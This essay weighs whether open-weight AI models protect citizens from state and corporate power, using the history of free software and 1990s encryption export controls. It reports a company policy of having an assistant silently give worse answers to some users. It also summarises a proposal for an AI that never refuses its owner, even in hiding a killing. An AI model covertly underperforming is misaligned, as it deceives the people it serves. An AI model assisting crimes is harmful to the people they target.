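# The Case That Open-Weight AI Models Protect Citizens Against State and Corporate Power

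## The argument and what it assumes

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained model as a file that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss were released this way. The best-known assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, run only on computers that their makers or the makers' partners control, and people use them over the internet.

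Since 2023 a loose collection of programmers, academics, investors and gun-rights campaigners has argued that this technical difference matters politically. They say that if AI becomes as important as its builders expect, people who can only rent access to it will depend on the company that provides it and on any government that can give that company orders, while people who hold a copy will not. By July 2026 companies were making a version of this argument in an industry letter, during a dispute over whether to ban open-weight models.

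### What someone has after downloading a model

A trained model consists of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a language model converts the text into numbers and combines them with its weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, to get a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training, which is slow and expensive, adjusts the weights until those probabilities are good. After training, anyone with the weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model.

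A model file with a hundred billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model is harder than storing it, because the machine has to keep the weights in fast memory and work through a large share of them for every word. The processing hardware and running time are usually called compute. Compute matters a great deal to the argument because copying the file doesn't provide any.

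Users of a closed model have no access to its weights. The model runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can log an exchange, filter it, refuse it, swap in a different model or close the user's account. In return, users get benefits such as a newer model every few months and no hardware to buy. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees no sense in people running their own models at home.

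A downloaded model runs on hardware the user controls, so the developer cannot see the prompts or cut off access. The user pays for the machine and the electricity, and the model's abilities stay as they were when it was downloaded. In an intermediate arrangement, a hosting company runs an open-weight model and sells access to it. The host can read prompts and cut people off just as a closed provider can, but the customer can move to another host that runs the same model or run it on their own hardware.

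People who hold a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes what the model does. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own documents, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing requests. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires many outputs but no access to the weights, so providers of closed models watch for it.

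A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and its data, or enough information about the data to rebuild it. Most open-weight models come with much less, so users can run and modify them but cannot check what went into them or rebuild them from scratch. Some also carry licences that restrict what users may do. Critics call it open-washing when a developer describes a model as open or open source while withholding rights or components that those words imply. Advocates often write "open source" when they mean open weights.

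### How the advocates argue it

The fullest early statement of the argument came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by a group that included many people with ties to OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for safety standards for frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) and possibly licences to develop them.

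Howard starts by observing that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a device will never do harm. If a regulator insists on a guarantee, the developer can only keep the model private and offer the public a narrow, supervised service. The people who still have full access can fine-tune the model, study its internals and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead over everyone else grows.

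Under licensing, Howard argues, powerful models would still be available to anyone who can afford to train one, anyone willing to steal the weights through blackmail, bribery or hacking, and anyone ambitious enough to rise into a job at the company or ministry that holds them. Howard priced training at about $100 million, which is within reach of large companies and most governments. On this account, licensing favors the wealthy and the unscrupulous and excludes the law-abiding public. Finally, Howard writes that large gaps in power have in the past led to violence and to the subservience of whole societies, and that even violence might not correct the imbalance if one group had sole use of the strongest technology ever built and the surveillance that comes with it.

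Howard's argument applies only if AI becomes enormously powerful. If progress hits a limit, licensing would be unnecessary and might favour incumbents somewhat, but society could live with that. Misuse would also do the most damage if AI became enormously powerful. Howard replies that most people are not criminals and will use the strongest models to create and to protect. He argues that governments should regulate how people use models, especially near sensitive infrastructure, but not how models are developed.

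Two claims in the middle of the argument are in tension. Howard holds that weights are so easy to copy that controlling them is pointless, and also that control would leave most people without them. Both can be true if copies circulate among insiders and thieves while ordinary people obey the law. But Howard's own list of "haves" includes everyone who gets a copy from a friend or a darknet site, and the more people who get copies this way, the less exclusive the power is.

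Later in 2023, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* raised the same worry much more briefly and diplomatically. Its 1,821 signatories included the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security researcher Bruce Schneier, the French and Taiwanese digital ministers, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies released weights. Most of the statement is about safety, and argues that outsiders who can examine a model will find its faults, as they have with other software. Only one sentence mentions power, warning that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate it in ways that hurt competition and innovation. The signatories also said they disagreed about how to manage and release open models, so their signatures are weak evidence that they all wanted the strongest models' weights published.

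Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focused on defence. His essay "My techno-optimism" responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Fortune (2023) reported. In a passage quoted by Unchained, Buterin complained that both the enthusiasts for faster technology and their opponents keep proposing to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. He proposed an alternative called d/acc, in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He argued that builders should speed up the technologies that protect people, and do so in the open. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that mountains and islands shelter free societies while the open steppe produces conquerors, and that good technology makes the world more mountainous.

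This is more selective than Howard's position, because someone who accepts d/acc still has to decide, model by model, whether a given set of weights helps defenders more than attackers. Buterin does run a model locally, though. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he described his private setup and warned readers not to copy the tools and assume that they were secure.

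Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who previously led public policy at the model developer Stability AI, saw American companies settling into a habit of releasing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI, which was founded on a promise of openness, released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) called the likely result digital feudalism, an economy in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work but must rent their "digital plows" from a handful of firms.

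Brooks explains well what customers of a closed provider lack. They have only the provider's word that their data will stay private or their access will continue, which Brooks calls a "parchment guarantee". A business that runs the model itself has a technical assurance, since its data never leaves the building. It can also test the model for hidden faults before relying on it and adapt it to its own work. Brooks counted over 160,000 shared derivatives of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama. Brooks concedes that frontier models take immense capital, that perhaps only companies with a lucrative business elsewhere will give them away, and that even those may stop. Brooks would also accept evaluations by outside testers before release.

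In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gives an example of a provider's power over its users. In mid-2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems on it. Anthropic reversed course, but Konwinski was worried that the company had assumed the decision belonged to it. Konwinski puts the cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions, far above Howard's figure of three years earlier. He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, which goes well beyond publishing model files, but grants that it would not match the budgets of the largest labs.

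George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai and blogs as geohot, took the feudal image furthest, in *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism* (2026). According to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, Hotz considers the problem institutional and does not accuse the heads of the labs of bad faith. He argues that a few organisations hold the compute, the talent and the authority to deploy, which makes them custodians of everyone else, whoever runs them. His remedy is a "free technical order" with several competing families of models, affordable hardware, models that run on the owner's machine, and a right to inspect, modify and fork them (start one's own version). AI Productivity objected that a customer can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in half a minute, whereas serfs could not change lords.

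*AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), a more personal piece that Hotz wrote that summer, sets out a "Plan L, for local", under which a person's AI never refuses its owner and works for nobody else. Such an assistant would find the cheapest hotel without favouring a booking site that had paid its maker, and would strip the advertisements from a Kindle. Hotz applies the principle even to an AI that helps its owner hide a killing, and compares it to a gun, which does not argue with the person holding it. Plan L has to be local because a company that hosted such a model would face the legal consequences. No sensible company would do so, and a hosted assistant will therefore always serve the company as well as its user. Hotz also expects a state that regulates AI to take citizens' graphics processors, as Franklin Roosevelt's government took their gold.

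A day later, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (2026), Hotz reported running the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 at home, and said the labs oppose open source out of "a fear of commodification". By November Hotz was more pessimistic, predicting in *My Empire of Dirt* (2026) that one lab's attempt at domination will start a world war and offering no remedy, not even local models. The posts are not fully consistent. In July Hotz insisted that nobody can take over the world with an AI's output, because factories, shipping and broken parts limit how fast things happen. If so, both monopolists and citizens running models at home have less to gain from AI than Hotz's feudal essay suggests.

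The comparison with guns has a constitutional version. In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Katherine Boyle (2025), an investor at Andreessen's firm, points out that the Second Amendment is the only one of the 27 that gives Americans a right to a particular technology. She reads it as the means of enforcing the First, arguing that freedom of speech withers if people lose their arms. She extends this argument to technology in general and never mentions open weights. Much of the essay also celebrates the Pentagon, which bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965. Boyle doesn't distinguish between making the nation stronger and making citizens more independent of the state, which are different goods.

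Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group, applied the idea directly to AI in July 2026, after a US order had kept Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline for 20 days. Its newsletter *OSD 384* accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that it should therefore be regulated. It reads the Second Amendment as embodying the idea that dangerous technology should be spread widely and that the good it does will counter the bad. Yet its practical advice is for Anthropic and OpenAI to sue the government, which would leave their models closed. A reader, not the newsletter, pointed out in a comment that companies with enormous bills are easy to pressure, while weights on people's own machines are harder to control.

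### Three claims that travel together

These writers all oppose concentrated control, but they make at least three different arguments for open weights. The monopoly claim, which is the main concern of Brooks and Konwinski, is that open weights stop a few companies from controlling AI. The matching claim is that open weights let citizens match the capabilities of institutions. Howard relies on it when asking what would happen if everyone had the full power of AI, and Hotz does when describing a loyal assistant used against the hotel industry. The capture claim is that open weights stop a government from controlling which AI its citizens may use. Both the Open Source Defense newsletter and Hotz's fear for the graphics processors concern this kind of control.

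Any one of them can hold while another fails. If eight companies competed fiercely to sell closed models, there would be no monopoly and dissatisfied customers could switch quickly, but a government could still order all eight to stop. If one company published a strong model and nobody ever published another, citizens would keep that model whatever the government did, but the companies with newer ones would get further ahead and divide the market among themselves.

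The argument also assumes that open weights empower citizens, not just developers. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that open-source software was meant to free computer users but freed developers instead, and that the open-weight movement has to decide whom it means to free. A start-up that builds a product on Qwen weakens the monopoly, but its customers may still depend on a company, though a smaller one, for access to AI.

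### The seven premises

Each claim rests on premises that its advocates do not always state. In the table, "needed" means that the claimed protection fails if the premise is false, and "in part" means that a weaker version of the premise is enough.

| Premise | Monopoly claim | Matching claim | Capture claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat:** companies and governments can and will use control over closed models against users | Needed, for companies | Needed, for either | Needed, for governments |
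| **Permanence:** nobody can in practice take back weights that people have downloaded | In part: businesses must be able to rely on a release | In part: an old copy survives but falls behind | Needed |
| **Parity:** the models citizens can run are close enough to the institutions' models to matter | Needed: customers must find open models good enough to switch to | Needed | In part: the model only has to be useful |
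| **Asymmetry:** open release helps citizens more than it helps the states and companies that can download the same file | In part: it must help challengers more than incumbents | Needed | Not needed |
| **Supply:** somebody will keep releasing strong weights | Needed | Needed | In part: existing copies still run but age |
| **Control:** having the weights gives the user real control over what the model does | In part: businesses must be able to adapt it | Needed | Needed: otherwise someone else's control could come inside the file |
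| **Cost:** harm from misuse of open weights does not cancel the protection they give | Needed | Needed | Needed |

All three columns include the threat and cost premises because these determine whether protection is worth having. The matching claim is the most demanding of the three, while the capture claim requires the least of the models themselves. The capture claim does not depend on asymmetry, because citizens keep their copies of a model even if their government downloads the same file.

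Brooks lists the fact that open models "may be impossible to withdraw" among their risks, because a developer might discover a dangerous capability only after release. For someone who fears an order to switch AI off, this permanence is the reason to want open models. If governments cannot withdraw a model, developers cannot recall it in an emergency either, so an advocate who relies on permanence has to accept whatever risk it adds.

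Parity and asymmetry both depend on compute. When Howard wrote, the best open models were about level with the cheaper commercial ones and behind GPT-4. Even if an open model matched the best, it would still matter who could run more of it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes today's AI systems as successors to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s because they are large, expensive and increasingly tied to the military. It says current trends do not favour a decentralised future. Mainframes did give way to personal computers, and Hotz is counting on roughly the same shift in AI.

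The capture claim can hold where the matching claim fails, because a model that nobody can withdraw may still leave a citizen no closer to equality with the state. In an invented case, a reporter investigating a tax ministry uses a closed model to read leaked documents, until the ministry presses the provider into closing the account. The reporter switches to an open-weight model on a home machine, which reads 200 pages an hour. It gets through the 5,000 pages in 25 hours, and the story is published. But the ministry has downloaded the same model and runs it on a thousand such machines. It can read 5,000 pages in a minute and a half, and can go through the reporter's published work, tax returns and known contacts while the home machine is still on its first batch.

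## The GNU licence, Linux and what free software did for users' independence

The idea that people should hold their own copies of the software they depend on is much older than language models. In his 1984 book *Hackers*, the journalist Steven Levy set down what he called the hacker ethic, an unwritten code that programmers at MIT had followed since the late 1950s. They thought access to computers should be unlimited, all information should be free, and people should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.

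The early MIT hackers had practical reasons to share software. The TX-0, the machine they worked on at night, had almost none, so they wrote their own tools and kept them on paper tape in a drawer, where anyone could take the best version and improve it. They despised IBM, whose customers handed their punched cards to a few privileged operators instead of using the computer themselves. The cypherpunks, who fought over encryption in the 1990s, shared much of this outlook.

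### How copyleft keeps a program free

Richard Stallman joined MIT's AI lab in 1971 and saw this community fall apart. As he recounts in *The GNU Project*, a company called Symbolics hired away nearly all the lab's hackers in 1981. The next year the lab bought a new computer and chose the manufacturer's operating system over the one its own staff had written. Users of the newer commercial systems had to sign a nondisclosure agreement even to get a copy that would run, and it came without the source code, the text programmers write that other programs turn into machine instructions. Stallman had already asked for the source code of the lab's printer control program so he could add missing features, and was refused. In January 1984 he resigned, so that MIT could not claim his work, and began writing a complete free operating system called GNU.

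"Free" here refers to liberty. Stallman supported himself for a while by selling tapes of his text editor, Emacs, for $150. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every user must have:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
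- Freedom 3: to pass on copies of their modified versions, which again requires the source code.

The numbering starts at 0 because the GNU Project added the freedom to run the program later than the others but considered it more basic. The freedoms must also be irrevocable for anyone who does nothing wrong, which is a legal version of the permanence premise.

Giving a program away does not secure these freedoms for the people who use it. MIT released the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, on terms that let anyone do almost anything with it. Computer makers added it to their commercial Unix systems and shipped it without source code, under the usual nondisclosure agreements. Stallman points out that although MIT released X as free software, most people who ran it had a proprietary version.

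His solution was copyleft, which the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes as using copyright to guarantee freedom instead of removing it. Suppose Ana writes a text editor and Ben's company wants to sell an improved version. Copyright law forbids this without Ana's permission. Ana keeps her copyright so that she can set conditions, and she permits everyone to run, copy, change and distribute the editor. Anyone who distributes it, changed or not, must do so on the same terms and supply the source code.

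Ben agrees and sells his version to Carla. Carla gets her licence directly from Ana and the other copyright holders, so she may study Ben's changes, send them to Ana or undercut Ben's price. If Ben withholds the source, he loses his only permission to distribute Ana's code. Ana can then sue him for ordinary copyright infringement, but Carla keeps her rights.

Most GNU programs use a licence of this kind, the GNU General Public License (GPL). According to the GNU Project, the GPL also helps programmers whose employers would rather keep their improvements private. Once the employer learns that it can legally distribute the improved program only as free software, it usually releases the work instead of throwing it away.

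### What happened to the vendors

By 1990 GNU lacked only a working kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, wrote one in 1991 and made it free software the following year. Most people call the combined system Linux, which annoys Stallman.

Linux then spread roughly as the monopoly claim would predict. Daniel Jeffries, who later worked for the Linux company Red Hat, recalls in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that recruiters told him in 1998 that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary Unix. Fortune (2013) reported that most telecom switching equipment moved to Linux in the mid-2000s and every major stock exchange between 2007 and 2010. By July 2026 Linux ran 61.7 percent of the websites whose operating system is known, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026). The true share may well be higher,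 because W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Unix for websites* (2026) lists a third of the sites on Unix-like systems as unidentified. Solaris and its old rival HP-UX each run less than 0.1 percent of all sites on Unix-like systems.

Customers saved money by switching to Linux. Amazon told US regulators that its technology costs in the third quarter of 2001 had fallen by $17 million, about a quarter, and IT World Canada reported in *LINUXWORLD* that the main cause was its move from Unix to Linux. Cheaper telecommunications also helped. Even Microsoft, whose leaders had called Linux a cancer, contributed more than 20,000 lines of code to the kernel in 2009. By Microsoft's own count, 66 percent of the processor cores that customers use in its Azure cloud run Linux.

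Azure is one of a handful of giant clouds, and the others also depend on free software. Amazon Web Services runs on Linux, as does Google's Android, which is on about 70 percent of the world's smartphones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race*. Google used Linux almost from the beginning. Marc Merlin, an engineer there since 2002, told a conference that the company would not exist without open-source software, Datamation reported. Chris DiBona, who managed Google's open-source programs, told Glyn Moody in *Interview with Google's Chris DiBona* (2007) that Google's engineers could ship the code, fix it and add features "without getting permission" or consulting the legal team. Google was using the freedoms Stallman had championed as it came to dominate online advertising.

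Google and Amazon were challengers when they adopted Linux, and free software was probably worth more to them then than it would have been to an incumbent. If every start-up had needed to buy a Solaris licence for each machine, there might have been fewer challengers and no less concentration, so Linux is not clearly to blame for the cloud giants. Still, a free operating system did not prevent concentration in the businesses built on top of it, where a newcomer also needed data centres, data and customers. The record on the monopoly claim is mixed, because free software broke the hold of the companies whose products it replaced but also made it cheaper for their successors to start.

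### Why a company can run free software and share nothing

The GPL's conditions apply when someone passes on a copy of the program. A person who searches on Google receives a page of results, but the software that produced it stays on Google's machines. Google hasn't given that person a copy, so it doesn't have to provide the source code, however much it has modified the free programs it uses.

In May 2007 someone asked on the Linux kernel mailing list where to find the source of Google's modified kernel. Jeff Garzik, a kernel developer, replied that Google did not have to publish its changes because it did not distribute its software. He called it "essentially a closed source company" as far as the kernel was concerned. Another developer, Alan Cox, corrected him the same day, pointing out that Google also sold a search appliance, a box that customers installed in their own offices, and had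 to provide the source of the kernel inside it. Firms that bought the appliance could therefore demand the kernel's source, but people who only used Google's website could not.

This gap follows from free-software advocates' belief that users must be able to modify a program privately without telling anyone. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* maintains that someone who chooses not to distribute a program wrongs nobody. That rule is sensible for a hobbyist with a customised text editor, but it has odd results when the private user is a company whose computers do much of the internet's work.

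Google did give a good deal back. DiBona told Moody that hundreds of its engineers were sending in fixes and bug reports, that it employed Andrew Morton, a leading kernel developer, and that it was spending $5 million that year on a scheme that paid students to write open-source code. He said demands for more didn't bother him because Google already did far more than the licences required, though he agreed that it should release more code. These contributions helped other programmers but gave people who used Google's services no control over those services.

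Stallman makes this distinction in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* He argues that free programs on a server liberate the company that operates the server, but not its users. The users don't even have a runnable copy of the program. They have to send their data to the operator, the state can subpoena that data, and the operator can change the program at any time without telling them. People who use closed AI models are in the same position.

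The Affero licence was an attempt to close the gap. The company Affero published the first version in March 2002 with help from Stallman's Free Software Foundation, according to *The fundamentals of the AGPLv3*, and the foundation issued its own version, the AGPL, in November 2007. Under the ordinary GPL, the duty to share source code applies when someone "conveys" a copy of the program. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) keeps the rule that using a program over a network does not count as conveying. But it also requires anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets the public use it over a network to offer those users the source of the modified version.

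Some well-known server programs, including the social network Mastodon, were released under the AGPL, but the software that mattered most to the cloud companies was not. The Linux kernel stayed under version 2 of the ordinary GPL, and Google long told its engineers not to use AGPL code. The AGPL also adds no requirements for a company that runs a program unmodified.

Even if every service had adopted the Affero GPL, users would still have depended on the operator. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL*, which promotes the licence, concedes that having the source gives people no control over the computing done on someone else's server, and does not tell them what other software on that server may be examining their data. The GNU Project could think of no licence condition that would fix this, and advises people to refuse such services and run their own copy of the program.

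### From source code to weights

Open weights let people run their own copy of an AI model, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has compared Llama with Linux. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a file of weights is a different kind of thing from source code.

A programmer who wants to know whether a program reports on its user can search the source code for the lines that do it, delete them and rebuild the program on an ordinary computer. A model's weights contain no such lines, though researchers can work out what some of the numbers do. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) mentions that some models use the word "delve" unusually often, which may come from Nigerian English in the training data. Outsiders can guess at that explanation, but they cannot trace it without the data.

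The three writers also find that two habits behind the success of open-source software work poorly with open-weight models. Programmers offer improvements back to the original project, as Intel and AMD do when they add support for their own chips to Linux. They also fork projects, as Apple did with free code to build the system underneath macOS. Both habits depend on having the material in the form its makers worked on. Someone who had only the weights of Llama 2 could adjust it but could not have built Llama 3, because the weights do not reveal exactly how the model was made.

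Nobel and colleagues underrate what people can do with weights. Someone who has them can distil them into a quite different model without seeing the original data. The thousands of published variants of Llama and Qwen are also forks of a sort. But they still depend on the developer of the base model, since anyone who has fine-tuned the old version must repeat the work when a better one appears. People still disagree about how much a developer must publish before a model deserves to be called open source, and the Open Source AI Definition is an attempt to settle this.

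Even if developers published everything, training a model would still be expensive. In *GitHub is my copilot*, a 2021 discussion on the programmers' news site LWN, a reader called pabs noted that even if GitHub's coding assistant were entirely free software, one person could not retrain it because they would lack the disk space, servers and graphics processors. Torvalds could start Linux alone as a student, and volunteers and companies could then extend it piece by piece, each paying for their own part. Training a large model is harder to divide, and somebody usually has to pay for the whole run. The supply premise is therefore considerably weaker for weights than it was for code.

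Copyleft also gave companies a reason to share their changes, which many open-weight licences do not provide. For example, OpenAI published gpt-oss under the permissive Apache licence, so a company may fine-tune it, sell the result and keep the new weights private, much as the Unix vendors did with their versions of X.

### Exit and a shared base

Defenders of the comparison answer that free software never promised to make companies equal. Jeffries stresses that it gives charities, schools and hobbyists the same building blocks as corporations and governments, without anyone having to ask permission. It also makes them less dependent on the software's original developer. DiBona made this point about Gears, a tool that let web applications work offline. He said Google published the code so that outside developers could rely on it, knowing that nobody could take it away by abandoning it, "because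 they have it too".

This is a fair description of what businesses got. Stallman had made GNU compatible with Unix so that Unix users could switch easily, and Amazon's savings in 2001 show that leaving a vendor could pay. Companies that stayed with their vendors presumably benefited too, since they could threaten to leave. The ability to leave was worth much less to people who wanted to stop using Google's search engine. They could download the same kernel, but they lacked an index of the web and a data centre to store it in.

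A language model is closer to the operating system than to the search engine in this respect, because the file contains most of what the developer's training produced. Stallman proposes a test for whether a task is a person's own computing, and so should stay under their control. The task is their own if they could do it without contacting anyone else's machine, given all the necessary programs and data and computers as fast as the job required. His clearest example is translation, and most of what people ask a chatbot to do would also pass. For years, though, someone who wanted a good translation without using a company's server might find no adequate program to run, a gap that open-weight models can fill.

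The test, however, assumes that the user has as much computing power as the task needs. That assumption was harmless for a text editor, but getting enough computing power is the hardest part of running the largest models. As a compromise, Stallman counts a rented server as the user's own if the user decides what software runs on it, though he warns that data is less secure there than at home. Someone who cannot afford the hardware for a large model can therefore still control the program, but they depend on another company for the machine.

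## The fight over public encryption in the 1990s

The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for most of the 1990s and tried to control who could publish it. It failed, and ordinary people obtained and kept software that their government wanted to restrict. This is the best precedent that advocates of open weights have for the capture claim.

The cypherpunks were programmers and mathematicians who traded ideas on a mailing list. One of them, Eric Hughes, set out their creed in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993. He defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals to the world. He argued that governments and companies gain by sharing what they know about people, so nobody should expect them to grant privacy out of kindness. The slogan "Cypherpunks write code" reflected his conclusion that people would have to build privacy themselves.

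Hughes promised that the code would be free for everyone in the world. He didn't much care who disapproved, because software "can't be destroyed" and nobody can shut down a system that is spread widely enough. Howard and Brooks applied this permanence premise to model weights some thirty years later. But Hughes also thought that privacy depended on cooperation, since an encrypted letter is no use to a friend who lacks the software to read it.

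### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann had already done what the manifesto recommended. In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in "trap doors" for the government. While the bill was pending, Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he said he wanted Americans to have it before it became illegal, and that he made it free so that it would spread widely enough "to inoculate the body politic".

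Under older methods, two people who wanted to write to each other secretly needed the same key, and someone had to carry it between them, so governments used couriers. PGP used public-key cryptography, a mathematical discovery of the 1970s, which gives each person two related keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the secret key opens it, so strangers can write to each other privately without a courier.

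PGP soon spread abroad, and the US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegally exporting a munition. Customs officers detained him at Dulles airport in November 1994 and questioned him without his lawyer, according to the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*. Prosecutors closed the case without an indictment in January 1996. By then Amnesty International was using PGP, and PGP was protecting people who reported abuses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet. A man in Latvia had written to thank Zimmermann on the day in 1993 when Boris Yeltsin shelled the Russian parliament. He wrote that if a dictator took over, people from the Baltic to the Far East would already be using PGP.

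MIT Press printed the whole source code of Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, as a $55 book in a typeface that a scanner could read. Anyone abroad could buy it, scan the pages and compile a working copy. The publisher asked the State Department to confirm that export controls did not cover the book, got no answer and published it anyway. Zimmermann pointed out that the government had let a printed book of other encryption code go abroad but had decided that a floppy disk with essentially the same contents was a defence article.

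Zimmermann supported the threat premise with historical evidence. The FBI had wiretapped Martin Luther King and spied on the anti-war movement, and Richard Nixon had kept a list of enemies. In the testimony, Zimmermann compared steaming open paper letters to fishing with a hook and line, and scanning email for keywords to fishing with a driftnet. US courts were then approving about 1,000 wiretaps a year, but in 1995 the FBI disclosed plans to make phone companies build enough capacity to tap one percent of all calls in the major cities at once. Zimmermann concluded that an agency would need computers to monitor that many calls, because it could never hire enough people to listen to them.

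Encryption is most useful against mass surveillance. Police can still seize a suspect's computer or question the recipients of their messages, but they cannot easily search everyone's mail.

### A chip with a spare key for the police

The Clinton administration responded with the Clipper chip, which was meant to give the public strong encryption while letting police listen in. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, describes the design. The chip encrypted conversations with Skipjack, a National Security Agency (NSA) cipher with an 80-bit key. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key to that conversation, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. The government would keep the second key in escrow, split between two agencies, so that police with a court order could recover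 the conversation's key and decrypt the call.

In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the police access built into Clipper. A receiving chip worked only if it got a valid field, but it tested validity with a checksum of only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could generate blocks until one was accepted, then hold an encrypted conversation with nothing in the field for the police to unlock. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw did not help eavesdroppers but could make Clipper no more useful to the government than products to which it held no keys.

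NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic objective and that businesses and individuals were free not to use it. That freedom was arguably a bigger weakness than the checksum, because people who wanted to hide something from the police had little reason to buy a phone with a police key when PGP cost nothing. Industry executives suspected that the government would realize this too, and that the voluntary standard would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

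### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up fewer than four printed pages. It was partly a political joke about export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle showed how to use a hash function to encrypt messages. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, and it told him that the code, his academic paper and his instructions in English were all subject to control. It later relented about the paper.

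Bernstein sued in February 1995. Zimmermann and Stallman submitted declarations supporting him, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for him, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that people write source code for other people to read. Cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and a computer can run it only after it is translated into object code. The court therefore concluded that requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint on speech, the kind of censorship that American courts distrust most. The rules also set almost no limits on officials, who could refuse a licence for anything they thought inconsistent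 with national security or foreign policy, had no deadline once they had referred a case to the president, and never had to defend a refusal in court.

The government objected that code makes computers do things. The majority answered that speech can have a function and still be speech. It wrote that if function settled the matter, the Supreme Court's case about a man who burned his draft card would have depended on whether the fire kept him warm. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that very few people who want encryption code intend to read it, and that most just want to scramble their messages.

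Programmers still cite the case for the principle that code is speech, but the ruling lasted less than five months. In June the Justice Department asked for a rehearing, as it announced in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). On 30 September the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then changed its export rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

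Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version containing controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

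That holding still stands, though it protects publishers less than the withdrawn opinion did. The court said judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The court did not strike down the export rules, and it left the trial judge to decide whether Junger could challenge the amended version.

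### What ended the controls

The amended rules of January 2000 let people publish encryption source code on the internet without first getting a licence, provided they notified the government.

No final court judgment forced this change. Bernstein's victory had already been withdrawn, and Junger's came after the change. The lawsuits did put pressure on officials, who rewrote the rules twice while Bernstein's case was pending and may have wanted to avoid losing again before the larger panel.

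Copying made the export controls on encryption futile. PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and foreign programmers were writing good encryption of their own. But the controls remained for most of a decade after they stopped being useful, so futility alone does not explain why they ended when they did.

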